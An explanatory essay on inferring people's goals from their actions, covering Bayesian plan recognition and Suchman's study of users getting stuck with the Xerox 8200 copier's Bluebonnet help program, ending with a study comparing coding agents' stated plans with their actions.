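# Inferring a user's intentions from behaviour, and how help goes wrong without a model of the user's situation

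## What does it take to infer an intention from behaviour?

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do or say. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Computer programs that offer help have to do it too, usually from much less evidence, such as a few keystrokes, a click on a menu, or a signal from a sensor under a lid. AI researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s. Psychologists have built models of how people do it, and the two groups now use much the same mathematics.

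The same action can serve many goals. A woman who opens a kitchen drawer may want a spoon to stir her coffee, a pair of scissors, or somewhere to hide biscuits from her children. She may also be checking whether the drawer still sticks. Her movement alone doesn't show which. People can also pursue the same goal through different actions. If she wants to stir her coffee, she could open the drawer, take a used spoon from the sink or simply swirl the cup.

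Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives the example of someone getting a gun, which is a step both in going hunting and in robbing a bank. An observer who sees only this can conclude at most that one of the two is under way, and even that requires assuming that nobody gets a gun for any other reason. If the same person then goes to a bank, they might be there to rob it, or they might be a hunter cashing a cheque on the way to the woods. Under Kautz's theory, the observer would infer robbery, because the theory assumes that everything observed belongs to one plan unless there is reason to think otherwise. This assumption about how people organise their day is often sensible, but the observer can't derive it from seeing the gun or the trip to the bank.

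### Goals, plans and situations

A goal is the outcome a person wants, such as stirred coffee. A plan is a sequence of steps meant to reach it, such as opening the drawer, taking a spoon and stirring. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) makes the same distinction. An intention adds commitment. Someone can want a biscuit and know how to get one, but she intends to eat it only once she has decided to.

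People use "intention" loosely for all of these. In *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for the AI conference AAAI, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) advise against using the phrase "intent recognition" at all, because philosophers use "intent" for at least two different mental states and the military uses it for the outcome the senior officer wanted. They distinguish three tasks instead. Activity recognition labels noisy sensor readings (as "pouring", for example). Goal recognition identifies the outcome the person wants. Plan recognition, which is also the usual name for the whole branch of AI, works out the structure of what the person is doing, including the steps still to come.

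In the tutorial's running example, Alice is making breakfast with a robot. She uses a mug for coffee, which needs ground beans, and a glass for juice, which needs pressed oranges. If Alice reaches for the mug, the robot can start grinding the beans, but it also needs to know whether she has already ground them. Her reach is no evidence of whether she will eat a bagel or cereal. The inference that she wants coffee also depends on her habit of using mugs for coffee and glasses for juice. In a household where people drink juice out of mugs, the same reach would be almost no evidence of which drink she wants.

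That habit is part of the situation, which is everything that gives an action its meaning: what the person believes, what has already happened, what is around them and what larger purpose they have. The woman opening the drawer would look the same on camera whatever the situation, but her likely intention would differ. If there is a fresh cup of coffee on the counter, a spoon is a good guess. If there is an unopened parcel, scissors are a better guess. If she has already opened three other drawers, she is probably looking for something and doesn't know where it is. If she is moving house tomorrow, she may be about to empty the drawer into a box.

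### Watching someone, or being addressed by them

It also matters whether the person wants the observer to understand. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the point that users expect question-answering computer systems to respond to goals and plans the users have not stated. Around 1981, the same three researchers distinguished two kinds of plan recognition, and Kautz and most later writers kept the names they chose. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches someone who is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, the person acts in a way meant to help the observer understand their purpose.

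A woman opening a drawer alone in her kitchen is a keyhole case. If she catches a guest's eye, opens the drawer and nods at the spoons, it is an intended case, and the guest can draw a much stronger conclusion. He can reason that if she had wanted him to take the scissors, she would have nodded at those. An observer in the keyhole case can't reason this way, because she did not choose her movements for anyone's benefit. Mirsky and colleagues also list adversarial recognition, where the person is actively hiding their intentions.

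*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* reports that the vast majority of current methods address the keyhole case. This case is an awkward fit for software that helps people. It is roughly right at first, since someone typing a letter is not signalling to the word processor. Once the program starts to respond, though, she may begin pressing keys to tell it something, while the program still handles each key press as if she were not signalling.

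### Bayes' rule

An observer who cannot deduce the goal has to weigh the candidates. Deduction fails even for someone who knows every relevant plan, and Kautz explains why with a trip to the supermarket. Suppose a man walks to the A&P on Franklin Street. A plan to buy food explains that quite well, but it does not imply it, since he could have driven, or gone to another shop. So the question becomes how well each possible goal accounts for what he did, and how plausible that goal was in the first place. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the two:

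P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". So the probability that a person has a certain goal, given what they just did, is proportional to how probable that goal was before they acted, multiplied by the probability that someone with that goal would act that way.

The first term on the right, P(goal), is the prior, the probability given to a goal before the observer has seen any action. It represents knowledge such as the fact that people open kitchen drawers for cutlery far more often than to hide biscuits. Kautz's own system had no priors. Its logic could narrow the explanations for the gun down to hunting or robbery, but could not represent the fact that hunters are far more common than bank robbers. He named the ability to do this as a major strength of the probabilistic approach over his.

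The second term, P(action | goal), is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action if the person had that goal. It is high if the woman wants a spoon and the spoons are in that drawer, and close to zero if she wants milk. It is easy to confuse the likelihood with the probability of the goal given the action, which is what we are trying to infer. A mother who wants to hide biscuits might be almost certain to open the drawer, so that goal would have a very high likelihood, but it would still be a poor guess because so few people who open drawers have biscuits to hide.

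The proportional sign conceals a division. To get actual probabilities, the observer works out prior times likelihood for every candidate goal and divides each result by the total:

P(goal | action) = P(goal) × P(action | goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidate goals)

The set of candidates is the hypothesis space. It contains every goal, or every combination of a goal and a set of beliefs, that the system can consider. As Kautz notes, a Bayesian analysis implicitly assumes that its hypotheses are exhaustive and do not overlap, and careful arithmetic cannot fix a list that fails to meet these conditions. The division makes the probabilities add up to one even if the woman's real goal is missing from the list, so some wrong goal may look nearly certain. If she wants both a spoon and the scissors, a list that treats them as alternatives also has no correct entry.

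### Where the person's beliefs come in

Priors can come from counting what people usually want. Likelihoods are harder to estimate because the observer needs some idea of how a person with a given goal would behave. The usual solution is to assume that people act fairly sensibly. A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would reach it with reasonable effort. An observer can reverse this reasoning and ask which goal would have made the observed actions a good choice. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand one another in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Later versions assume that a person usually takes the best available action but sometimes takes a worse one.

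But people act sensibly on what they believe, which may be false. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tell of a student, Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday to a library that turns out to be locked. Probably he wants a book and wrongly thinks the library is open. Or he suspects that it is closed and needs the book so badly that he will take the chance. If he is already carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know perfectly well that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. The walk is identical in each story. A strong desire with a doubtful belief predicts it about as well as a mild desire with a confident one, so the observer has to infer the two together:

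P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(action | goal, belief)

The calculation now needs a model of the person's situation, because the likelihood depends on what they believe as well as what they want, and their beliefs depend on what they have been able to see.

Experimental evidence suggests that people reason this way. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people simple animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots, so at least one is always missing. In one scene the student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to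 find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears in the scene.

Across 73 such scenes, a model that inferred beliefs and desires jointly matched viewers' ratings of what the student wanted with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simpler version, which assumed the student always knew where every truck was, reached 0.72. For ratings of what the student believed, the full model reached 0.78 and the simpler version showed no correlation. So leaving out false beliefs makes inferences about goals worse too, and goals are what a helper cares about most.

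These figures measure agreement with 16 other observers, not accuracy, because a cartoon student has no real preference to be right about. The researchers also left five further scenes out of the analysis because no rational student would have taken those routes, but a person struggling with an unfamiliar machine may well take one.

Beliefs are also harder to infer from behaviour than goals are. Baker and colleagues observed in the 2011 paper that when someone reaches for a glass, the movement directly indicates what she wants, but no movement indicates as directly what she thinks is in the glass. One shortcut is to assume that the person knows whatever the observer knows. Pollack, in *A Model of Plan Inference*, found that existing models of conversation made this assumption and argued that it often makes them fail. In particular, a system that assumes this has no principled way to answer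 a question that arises from a plan that cannot work.

Suppose a woman opens a kitchen drawer to get the scissors, not knowing that somebody moved them last night and the drawer now holds only tea towels. An observer that knows about the move, and assumes that she does too, will conclude that she wants a towel and may pass her one, when she needed to be told where the scissors went. People often need help because they are mistaken about something, and an observer that assumes they share its correct beliefs cannot see the mistake.

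### Two ways for help to fail

The program may give no help because its sensors pick up nothing useful or no goal on its list fits. The person is then stuck, but no worse off than with an ordinary machine. She can usually tell that she is on her own, so she can look for a manual or a colleague.

The other failure is help that misleads. The program responds to a goal the person does not have or a step she has not taken, and she reads the response as an informed comment on what she is doing. If the next instruction appears, she assumes the last step went well, and if the same instruction comes back, she assumes she did something wrong. These assumptions are reasonable because they are usually correct between people.

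People can find sense in random answers. In an experiment published in 1967, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask a man in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. They believed he was a counsellor and took his answers as advice, although the answers were random. One student asked whether to come to school every evening to study, got a "no", and reported that the counsellor had told him not to. When two answers contradicted each other, students decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind, or had some deeper purpose. The students had reason to trust the man, and people may give a machine less credit. But because the students supplied all the coherence themselves, a user's feeling that a system has understood her is weak evidence that it has.

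Misleading help also makes the evidence for the next inference less reliable. The woman acts on the response she got, and the program treats her action as new evidence of what she originally wanted. A Xerox copier of the early 1980s, which inferred its users' intentions from the few actions it could detect, had this kind of problem with people who were trying to make copies.

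## How did a Xerox copier try to work out what its users wanted?

The copier was the Xerox 8200, a large office machine that could collate, staple, reduce and print on both sides of the paper. In its advertisements, a figure in a scientist's white lab coat assured customers that they only had to press the green start button, but customers complained that the machine was "too complicated". Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that a delegation of customer service managers brought the complaint to the company's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where she was a doctoral student in anthropology. Her colleague Austin Henderson writes in *Xerox Operability Project* (2025) that the request came in December 1980 and that the idea was to put a display on a copier.

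The complaint puzzled the machine's designers, because even an elaborate photocopier is fairly simple. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in real offices and found them visibly confused. She was as confused as they were, and decided she needed video to understand what was going wrong. PARC became an 8200 customer itself, and from March to May 1981 people came by appointment to do their own copying jobs on camera. Many were scientists and engineers, and they struggled too. Suchman concluded that people struggled because they were unfamiliar with this particular machine, and that no improvement to the instructions would spare newcomers the work of making sense of it.

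Richard Fikes, an AI researcher at PARC who had co-written the planning program STRIPS, tried to improve the instructions anyway. His program, Bluebonnet, ran on a computer attached to the copier and showed text and drawings on a screen.

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) explains the appeal of such a program through research on how people teach each other to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, an instructor starts with a minimal description, watches the learner, and adds detail if needed. Instructors who write or tape the lesson can't watch, so they try to prevent every misunderstanding in advance and explain too much. A printed manual has the same weakness. Bluebonnet was an attempt to give a machine with built-in instructions some of the benefit of an instructor who watches.

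### From a form to a plan

*The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes, 1983) divides the program's work into three stages: getting a description of the task from the user, deciding how to do it, and directing the user through it. The source is a set of slides for a talk in Rochester, New York, where Xerox developed its copiers.

The description came from a form on the screen. Users needed to know how the machine worked to use the copier's ordinary control panel, but the form's questions were only about the originals and the copies they wanted. Fikes's one-page summary, *Bluebonnet*, gives the example of "Copies on standard paper?" where the panel would have had "Top or bottom paper tray?" Other questions covered whether the original was bound, roughly how many images it had, how many copies the user wanted, and whether to staple them, shrink them or print on both sides. The user could answer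 in any order and change any answer, and the form estimated how long the job would take.

The copier then used a set of rules to infer facts that the user had not supplied. If the original was bound and the user could not unbind it, the job needed the Bound Document Aid, a glass plate with a sliding cover underneath the document handler, which automatically feeds in a stack of loose pages. An original of more than 50 sheets was too thick for the document handler, and a copy of more than 35 sheets was too thick for the stapler.

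The program used the completed description to select a plan. Fikes lists eight plan generators in *Main Points in Bluebonnet Demo*. These were templates for kinds of copying job, each with conditions the description had to meet. For one-sided copies of loose one-sided pages, for example, the pages had to suit the document handler, and the user could ask for stapling only if the copies were collated and thin enough. If someone asked for something impossible, such as two-sided copies that were not collated, the program explained the restriction and suggested a change.

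Some plans included a stage that a newcomer probably wouldn't expect. Suppose someone wants five two-sided copies of an article in a bound journal. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose pages in the document handler, so the plan was to make a loose master copy on the glass, one page at a time, and then feed it through the handler to make the five. None of this was on the form, and the user could learn it only from the instructions.

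At this point the program had a goal and a plan, both of which were its designer's reconstruction of what the user wanted. The next step, as Suchman describes it, was to ascribe the plan to the user. The reasoning was that the screen would present the plan as instructions, and the user would follow the plan by following them. The program could then treat anything she did to the machine as a step in the plan.

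Bluebonnet's method can be described in terms of Bayes' rule, although it did not calculate probabilities. Once the user had filled in the form, one goal had in effect a prior of 1 and every other goal a prior of 0. Zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so nothing the user did at the copier afterwards could count as evidence that she wanted something else. To change the goal, she had to go back to the form, using a button labelled "Change Task Description". Fikes expected people to use it. He noted in his slides that task descriptions evolve, because people start out not knowing what the machine can and can't do, or how long each option takes.

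What remained to be inferred was how far along the plan she had got.

### Working backwards from the last step

The obvious way to give instructions is to start with the first and move on each time the user finishes one. Bluebonnet started from the end. Suchman reproduces the procedure for copying a page from a bound document, which goes roughly like this:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Tell the user to raise the document handler.
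3. Tell the user to place the original on the glass and slide the document cover over it.
4. Get the copier ready.
5. Tell the user to press Start. For this, the panel must have the right settings (if not, try step 1), the handler must be up (if not, try step 2), the cover must be shut (if not, try step 3) and the copier must be ready (if not, try step 4).
6. Complete the printing. For this, the copier must be printing (if not, try step 5).

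When a user finishes the form, the program checks step 6, finds that the copier is not printing, and goes back to step 5. The panel doesn't have the right settings yet, so the program goes back to step 1 and sets them, which needs nothing from the user. Then it starts from the end again. The panel settings are now right, but the handler is still down, so the screen shows the instruction to raise it and stays there. When the user raises the handler, a sensor registers the change and the program runs the whole check again. This time it finds the cover open and displays step 3. Once the user shuts the cover and the copier is ready, it displays step 5.

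This has advantages over a fixed sequence. If the user raises the handler before being told to, the program skips that instruction. If she undoes an earlier step, the next check finds the unmet requirement and the program repeats the instruction. In his speaking notes, Fikes adds that the designer doesn't have to work out every situation that might follow each step. The designer only has to list what each step requires and where the program should go if a requirement isn't met.

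The program could also do all this without knowing how the machine had got into its present state. It treated a raised handler the same way whether the user had just lifted it because the screen told her to or a colleague had left it up after lunch.

### What the copier could detect

According to Fikes's slides, the machine's state had 93 fields, including whether the document handler was open, whether it held a document, whether there were copies in the output tray, whether the "Add Paper" light was on, and whether the copier was ready. The program also received whatever the user selected on the screen. Four more fields tracked the plan, such as whether the copier had copied the first page or completed the first pass of a two-pass job. These four fields were nearly all the memory the program had, and none of them recorded what the user had tried or how an earlier attempt had turned out.

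The copier could detect almost nothing of what people did at it. Suchman filmed first-time users, often in pairs so that they would explain themselves to each other, and sorted her transcripts into four columns. These held the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, the machine's displays, and the designer's rationale for those displays. Most of what let her follow the users' intentions was in the first column. They read instructions aloud, asked each other what a word meant, pointed at parts and looked back at the screen. The copier had no microphone or camera. It could not read the pages it copied, so it could not detect that they had come out in the wrong order. It also could not detect whether there was a document on the glass. *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), which prints a talk she gave in 1986, compares this to seeing the user's actions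 "through a pin-hole".

Fikes's design worked around the machine's limited view of the user by ending each screen with an action that a sensor could detect. In step 3, the user had to place her original face down on the glass, lined up with a guide, and then slide the cover shut. Only the cover had a sensor. When it closed, the program moved on as though she had followed every instruction on the screen correctly. Suchman points out that the user, seeing a new instruction, would also conclude that she had.

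The next screen at least displayed the assumption that the first page to be copied was on the glass, just above the instruction to press Start. A user who read this and knew it was false could fix the problem. But if she had put the page in the wrong place without realising it, the statement would only reassure her.

### Why prediction seemed safe

Suchman explains why this looked reasonable. She writes that using the copier had four properties that seemed to make it more predictable than ordinary conversation.

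- People use a copier to get something done. Someone standing at one is probably not there to pass the time.
- The machine's functions define the possible goals. It can't make coffee, so nobody needs to consider whether the user wants some.
- The work is a procedure, and the machine partly enforces its order. Nobody can put a book on the glass while the document handler is down.
- The designer can specify what counts as doing each step adequately. The cover is either shut or it isn't.

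Together these describe a closed domain, a setting where someone can list the possible goals and relevant actions in advance. The user had picked her goal from a short list, unlike the woman at the kitchen drawer.

Some of these properties are weaker than others, though. The last one conflates specifying a standard with checking whether someone has met it. Fikes could state exactly how a page should lie on the glass, but the copier had no way to detect whether it did. The second property limits what people can accomplish with the machine, but not necessarily what they are trying to do at a given moment. They might be testing a button or trying to undo a mistake.

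Suchman also contrasts two ideas of what makes a response relevant. It might anticipate what the other person will do, which requires good prediction, or respond to what the person has just done, which requires good perception. In her analysis, Bluebonnet used prediction to produce the effect of perception. Its plan already contained the user's next move, so one sensor signal was enough to bring up an instruction that seemed to answer that move.

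### Two jobs that went well

This often worked. In one of Suchman's recordings, two women want two-sided copies of a bound journal, so they first need the loose master copy. The screen shows an instruction to pull a latch and lift up to the left. One woman reads it aloud while the other struggles with the latch, then reads it twice more. Her partner looks at the picture, says "Oh, the whole thing", and raises the entire document handler. The sensor detects this and the next screen appears.

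Now they have to centre the journal on the "registration guide". The partner doesn't know what that is and decides it must be "this line thingy here". They first look for the document cover in the wrong place, then find it and slide it shut. They follow the on-screen instruction to press Start.

The program registered three events (handler up, cover shut, Start selected), each followed by the correct response. It did not register the hesitation, the repetition or the guess about the guide. Suchman notes that the woman reading aloud did very well what the system was designed to attempt, because she broke the instructions into pieces and timed them to her partner's movements. The recording is therefore good evidence that the instructions arrived in the right order, but weaker evidence that they would have been enough for someone working alone.

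Some of the copier's apparent responsiveness was luck. In another session, a user read that she needed the Bound Document Aid and began to ask where it was. Before she could finish, the screen changed to a picture of it. The program could not detect her question. The copier had just finished setting its control panel, and the new screen would have appeared then even if she had said nothing.

The backward check helps when the two women with the journal find that its pages are larger than standard paper. They go back to the form, ask for a reduction and tell the machine to proceed. A fixed sequence of instructions would have had them raise the handler, place the journal and close the cover again. Bluebonnet instead checks the requirements for pressing Start, finds the handler up and the cover shut, and goes straight to the instruction to press Start.

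One of the women had predicted this. She told her partner that a little "start" box would come up in a minute because it had the time before, though that time the program had taken them through two more screens of instructions first. She expected the program to carry on from what they had already done. It had no record of that, and displayed the Start button based on the positions of the handler and the cover. The journal happened to be still on the glass, but the same button would have appeared if they had taken it away and shut the cover again.

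## Why did the copier and its users end up waiting for each other?

In other sessions, the sensors missed things that mattered a great deal. Suchman gave her users copying jobs that she had seen cause trouble in real offices, then left them alone with the machine. She did not decide in advance which errors to count, because she thought nobody yet had a good description of what people do when they follow instructions. She chose beginners because practised users no longer show the work it takes to understand a machine. Filming people like this is a good way to learn how misunderstandings develop, but it can't show how common each kind is.

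### Four copies of page one

Two users want four copies of a loose three-page document. The screen shows an instruction to place all the originals in the document handler, with the first page on top. One of them puts in only the first page.

She had some reason to, since older copiers took pages one at a time on the glass, and this one still worked that way for bound originals. Suchman finds no sign that either user read the instruction. People consult instructions when they think they have a problem, and this woman thought she already knew how to load a copier. Suchman suspects this is a large part of why users ignore instructions, which designers often complain about.

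A sensor registers a document in the handler. The screen then shows a message that the document to be copied is in the handler, with an instruction to press Start to make four copies. The woman looks for the button on the machine until her partner points to it on the screen. She presses it, and four copies come out.

A user looks at the copier's screen and asks, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the copier would realise from her question that she had loaded it wrongly. The screen shows a message that the copies have been made and an instruction to remove the originals, and she says, "Okay."

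She takes page one out. The handler is now empty, so the next instruction is to collect the copies from the output tray. But she is already holding page two over the handler. "Does it say to put it in yet?" she asks, and puts it in. The sensor detects a document, as it did before she removed page one, and the screen returns to the instruction to remove the originals.

She starts reading this aloud, then adjusts it to fit what she has done. She says she has moved the original and put in the second one. Everything then stops, because she has loaded page two and expects the copier to offer her the Start button again, while the program has printed its four copies and will not go on until the handler is empty.

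From the start, the woman's understanding of the sheet of paper didn't match the program's plan. She took the sheet to be page one of three and expected Start to copy that page. The plan treated whatever was in the handler as the whole document, because the instruction had been to put all of it there. Four copies was the right result either way, so she had no reason to suspect a problem when they came out. The mismatch showed only when she loaded page two to copy it next, and the program treated it as an original that she had not yet removed.

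In this dialogue of the deaf, each side's responses rest on a wrong assumption about what the other is doing, and the mistake goes unnoticed. Suchman calls the way this happens a garden path, a term from the study of conversation. Speakers on a garden path miss a misunderstanding at first and carry on. By the time they notice that something is wrong, they may be unable to work out where it began.

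People often catch misunderstandings early. Suchman quotes a medical consultation in which a doctor asks a patient about palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that his feet don't hurt but they do swell sometimes. The doctor could have written down "no", since that was formally an answer, but instead explains that palpitations are when your heart starts beating very fast, and the patient then answers the question the doctor had meant. The woman at the copier gave it a similar chance to catch the misunderstanding when she asked whether it had made four of the first. But the copier could detect only the page, the button and the empty handler, so it missed her question.

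To get unstuck, she needed to take page two out again, collect the four copies and start over with the whole document. The instruction on the screen was the correct first step, but she had just removed an original, so she read the instruction as a description of what she had already done.

### How users read the copier's responses

Suchman traces much of the trouble to expectations that people bring from dealing with each other. They take a new instruction as a sign that the last step went well, and silence as a sign that they haven't finished. A repeated instruction may mean either that they should do the same thing again or that they did it wrong.

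These expectations can be useful even with a copier. One pair reached the instruction to take their copies from the output tray and took the originals out of the document handler instead. Nothing happened for 15 seconds, which prompted one of them to look round, say "Oh, the output tray", and find the right part.

The expectation about new instructions caused more harm. Several pairs got stuck when they had to slide the document cover over a bound original. They had just raised the whole document handler, mistook it for the cover, and pushed it back down. The program's backward check found the handler down, so the program returned to the instruction to raise it. When this happened to the two women with the journal, one told the other that she must have closed the cover properly. Her partner objected that she had not slid anything to the left, as the instruction required, but had "just banged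 it down". They still accepted the new screen as the next step.

The mistake was unlucky because, as Suchman points out, lowering the handler was the only wrong action the program would have responded to at that point. If the users had moved any other part, the screen would have stayed the same and they would probably have kept looking for the cover.

Once people noticed that they had seen an instruction before, they had to decide what the repetition meant. Sometimes it meant "do it again", as when someone copying a bound document has to place each page on the glass in turn and the screen repeats the instructions for each one. In the loop, reading it that way didn't help. One pair went through the repeated instruction line by line, saying "We did that" after each line. Then they selected "Change Task Description", apparently hoping for a next step, and got the opening form. They tried the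 Help button to find out why the form had come back, but it offered to explain the questions on the form.

Another pair in the loop decided that they had done their part and the copier would do the rest. When nothing happened, they reread the screen and found that the handler had to be raised to make room to place the document on the glass. Every user got this same explanation, but the pair took it as a comment on their own document and concluded that it was not on the glass correctly. That would have been a sensible inference if a helpful person had repeated the instruction, but the copier could not detect how the document was lying.

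People rarely get caught in a loop like this, because someone whose instruction has failed usually rephrases it. The closest human equivalent Suchman finds is a bad telephone line, where both people keep saying "hello" and neither can tell whether the other is answering or calling. One of them ends the loop by asking "Can you hear me?", but Bluebonnet had no equivalent question.

### An alarm with no fault, and a form with two meanings

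Users could also become convinced that something was wrong when nothing was. Two people wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document, a job that starts with making one loose master copy. They copied the first page for the master and the screen moved on, which should have reassured them. But they had looked in the output tray, and one of them said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." Her partner asked what to do, and they both studied the screen for a long time.

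Suchman calls this a false alarm. The screen showed the correct next step for making a master copy, but the users were asking how to fix a fault. An overview at the start of the job had explained the master copy, which they had evidently not understood. The copier could not detect their confusion, so it could not explain again.

Later, once the master was finished, the same pair decided that the machine would make the other four copies automatically, and waited. After 11 seconds, one of them wondered whether they had to start over for each of the five. The program was waiting for them to lower the document handler. The instruction was on the screen, but they thought the procedure was finished. Suchman suggests that they saw lowering the handler as tidying up, like putting away the bowls after baking a cake. So this pair and the copier were also waiting for each other, even though the pair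 had done every step correctly until then.

The two women with the journal had a different problem, caused by the form. They had made their loose master, but the two-sided copies came out with the pages in the wrong order, so they ran the job again. They didn't change the form because they were still making two-sided copies of a bound journal, so the program started from the beginning, with the instruction to raise the handler and make a master. One of them thought the machine would continue "after it realizes that we've done all that".

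After eight seconds of silence, they checked the form, decided it was fine, and went on. The same instruction came back. Then one of the women tried to trick the copier by raising the handler and lowering it again, hoping it would "think we're done". The screen changed, then changed back. Suchman notes that the trick would have worked if the woman had also opened and closed the document cover. Finally they returned to the form and, with one of them saying "Not anymore", answered "No" to the question of whether the document was bound.

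The form correctly described the users' overall purpose, which was to copy a bound journal, but no longer described what they wanted to do next. Suchman argues that this problem is general, because any stated intention is part of a larger purpose and contains smaller ones.

The women were also the ones who solved the problem. They worked out what the program's plan must be and gave the program a description that would produce the instructions they needed. By then they were using the handler and the form to send the copier messages, while the program still treated the handler's position as a fact about the machine.

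### Would another sensor have been enough?

A sensor that counted pages could have helped the woman with the single sheet. The opening form already included the question "About how many images are to be copied?", so the program could have compared her answer with the count. If she had entered 3 and the handler had then fed in one sheet, the program could have asked whether there were more pages.

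Suchman reproduces the form, but her analysis of this case does not mention the question or the woman's answer. If she was thinking one page at a time, she may have entered 1. A mismatch would also have been ambiguous, because the form asked only for a rough number, a sheet can have an image on each side, and a cautious user might want to try a single page first. Still, a question on the screen would have taken her a few seconds to answer, and would probably have prevented the impasse if she had entered 3.

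Suchman anticipates this objection in a footnote, granting that a test for whether there is more than one page is easy to imagine. But an observer knows what the woman intended because of what she said, and a test is a substitute for hearing her say it. Some misunderstandings will be easier to test for than others.

Her other cases support this, and most of them didn't call for a sensor. In the loop, the sensors had already registered enough. The handler went up, the screen showed the instruction to close the cover, and the handler came down. A program that recorded those events could have displayed a message that this was the document handler and the cover was underneath it. Bluebonnet checked only the current positions of the parts, so it treated the user as someone who had not started.

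A record of the previous job would also have helped the women with the journal, but it would not have shown what they wanted. Pages in the wrong order might be a good reason to make a new master, so the program would have had to ask whether they wanted to keep the old one.

There was no fault in the false alarm, so no sensor could have detected one. A line on the screen saying that this was the master copy and that the five copies would come later might have been enough. It would have needed to appear when the first page came out, because that was when the users counted and started to worry.

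These repairs are all easy to make, and none needs a theory of human action. But they are obvious mainly because Suchman watched the tapes. Even with all of them added, the copier would have no way to detect a user saying aloud that something else is wrong. Still, a copier has a limited number of functions, and watching enough beginners might reveal most of the mistakes that matter.

### Were plans to blame?

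Suchman thinks the underlying problem was that the designers confused plans with actions, not just that the copier lacked sensors or messages. Her thesis opens with a comparison of two kinds of navigator, taken from the anthropologists Thomas Gladwin and Gerald Berreman. A European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage trying to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with an objective and steers by the wind, the waves and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. At any moment he can point to where he is going, but he can't describe his course.

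Suchman claims that all purposeful action is like the Trukese navigator's, even when the person has a chart. A plan helps people think about an action beforehand and explain it afterwards, but it leaves out most of what they do during the action, because that depends on circumstances they could not have foreseen. On this view, a program goes wrong when it assumes that a plan produces the user's behaviour.

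The recordings are strong evidence that the copier had too little access to its users' situation, but weaker evidence for the claim about plans. The woman with the single sheet planned to copy one page at a time, and she followed that plan so confidently that she was holding page two ready before the screen showed any instruction to load it. Her plan predicted her behaviour very well, but it was different from the one Bluebonnet had ascribed to her.

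Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, attacked the broader claim. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had spent decades modelling thought as the manipulation of symbols, by which he and Vera mean patterns that can stand for things, including objects and movements. They objected to an example in Suchman's book of taking a canoe through rapids. She had written that you might plan a route beforehand, but that once you are handling the canoe you effectively abandon the plan and rely on your skills.

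Vera and Simon thought that anyone likely to have to do this would be foolish to get into the canoe. They said that most human plans are strategies, in which each move depends on what is happening at the time. A good plan for the rapids includes a rough path and ways of getting back to it after avoiding a rock. It also keeps the canoeist away from places where she would have to improvise. They added that stunt performers often say 99% of the work is in the planning.

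They conceded that planning without feedback doesn't work, and that the world is far too complicated for anyone's internal model to capture. A system therefore has to keep checking its model against what it perceives. But they saw no reason why a symbolic program could not do this, and they gave examples of programs that did.

Bluebonnet's plan was also a simple strategy in Vera and Simon's sense, because its backward check chose each instruction according to the state of the machine. It got stuck because the state of the machine gave it so little information about the user, and because its plan for loose pages had no branch for someone who loads them one by one. A symbolic program could have such a branch, so the copier doesn't refute Vera and Simon. But calling plans strategies doesn't solve the designer's problem, because someone still has to think of the branch and the program has to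 detect when a user has taken it.

Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, and later drew on the exchange for the opening chapter of her book's second edition (2007). She left the book's original text almost unchanged, adding footnotes where her choice of words had caused problems she hadn't foreseen. She still maintained that plans and instructions rely on people to deal with circumstances that the plans can't fully specify, and that a machine has far less access to those circumstances than its user does. She also described her copier sessions as a study of people following instructions, rather than of people using a machine during their ordinary work.

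The disagreement may be narrower than it looked. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, argues that Simon, Vera and other AI theorists misread Suchman as offering situated action as an alternative to planning. They could then defend planning by pointing out that people obviously make plans, which she had never denied. She was asking how people use plans. But the confusion was partly due to her wording. She had written that plans as such do not determine the course of action, and Vera and Simon noticed that, on the same page as the remark about abandoning the plan, she allowed that the plan might still determine how the canoeist starts out.

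Duguid also identifies one of the two men in Suchman's best-known recording as Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator and another founder of AI. Vera and Simon thank Newell in their article for helping to sharpen their ideas. In the recording, the two men's attempts to photocopy some documents can look like deliberate comedy, and Newell's expertise in planning programs evidently did not help him much.

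A reviewer of the first edition raised what seems to me a harder problem for Suchman.

Leudar, in *Book reviews*, accepted her criticism of systems in which representations alone drive actions. But he wanted to know how situated actions come to be rational without deliberation, and he did not accept "people just do it" as an answer. Anyone trying to build a better help system has the same complaint, because her account explains why Bluebonnet failed but does not specify a program that would succeed.

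### Agents that write down their plans

The dispute was hard to settle partly because people's plans are mostly in their heads, so nobody could compare them with what people did. AI agents that write software now leave a record of both. They often state what they are going to do, then carry out logged actions, such as reading files and running commands, and finish with a summary for the user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these three records using a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers.

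They sorted the steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. This doesn't seem to have been a sign of failure, since developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

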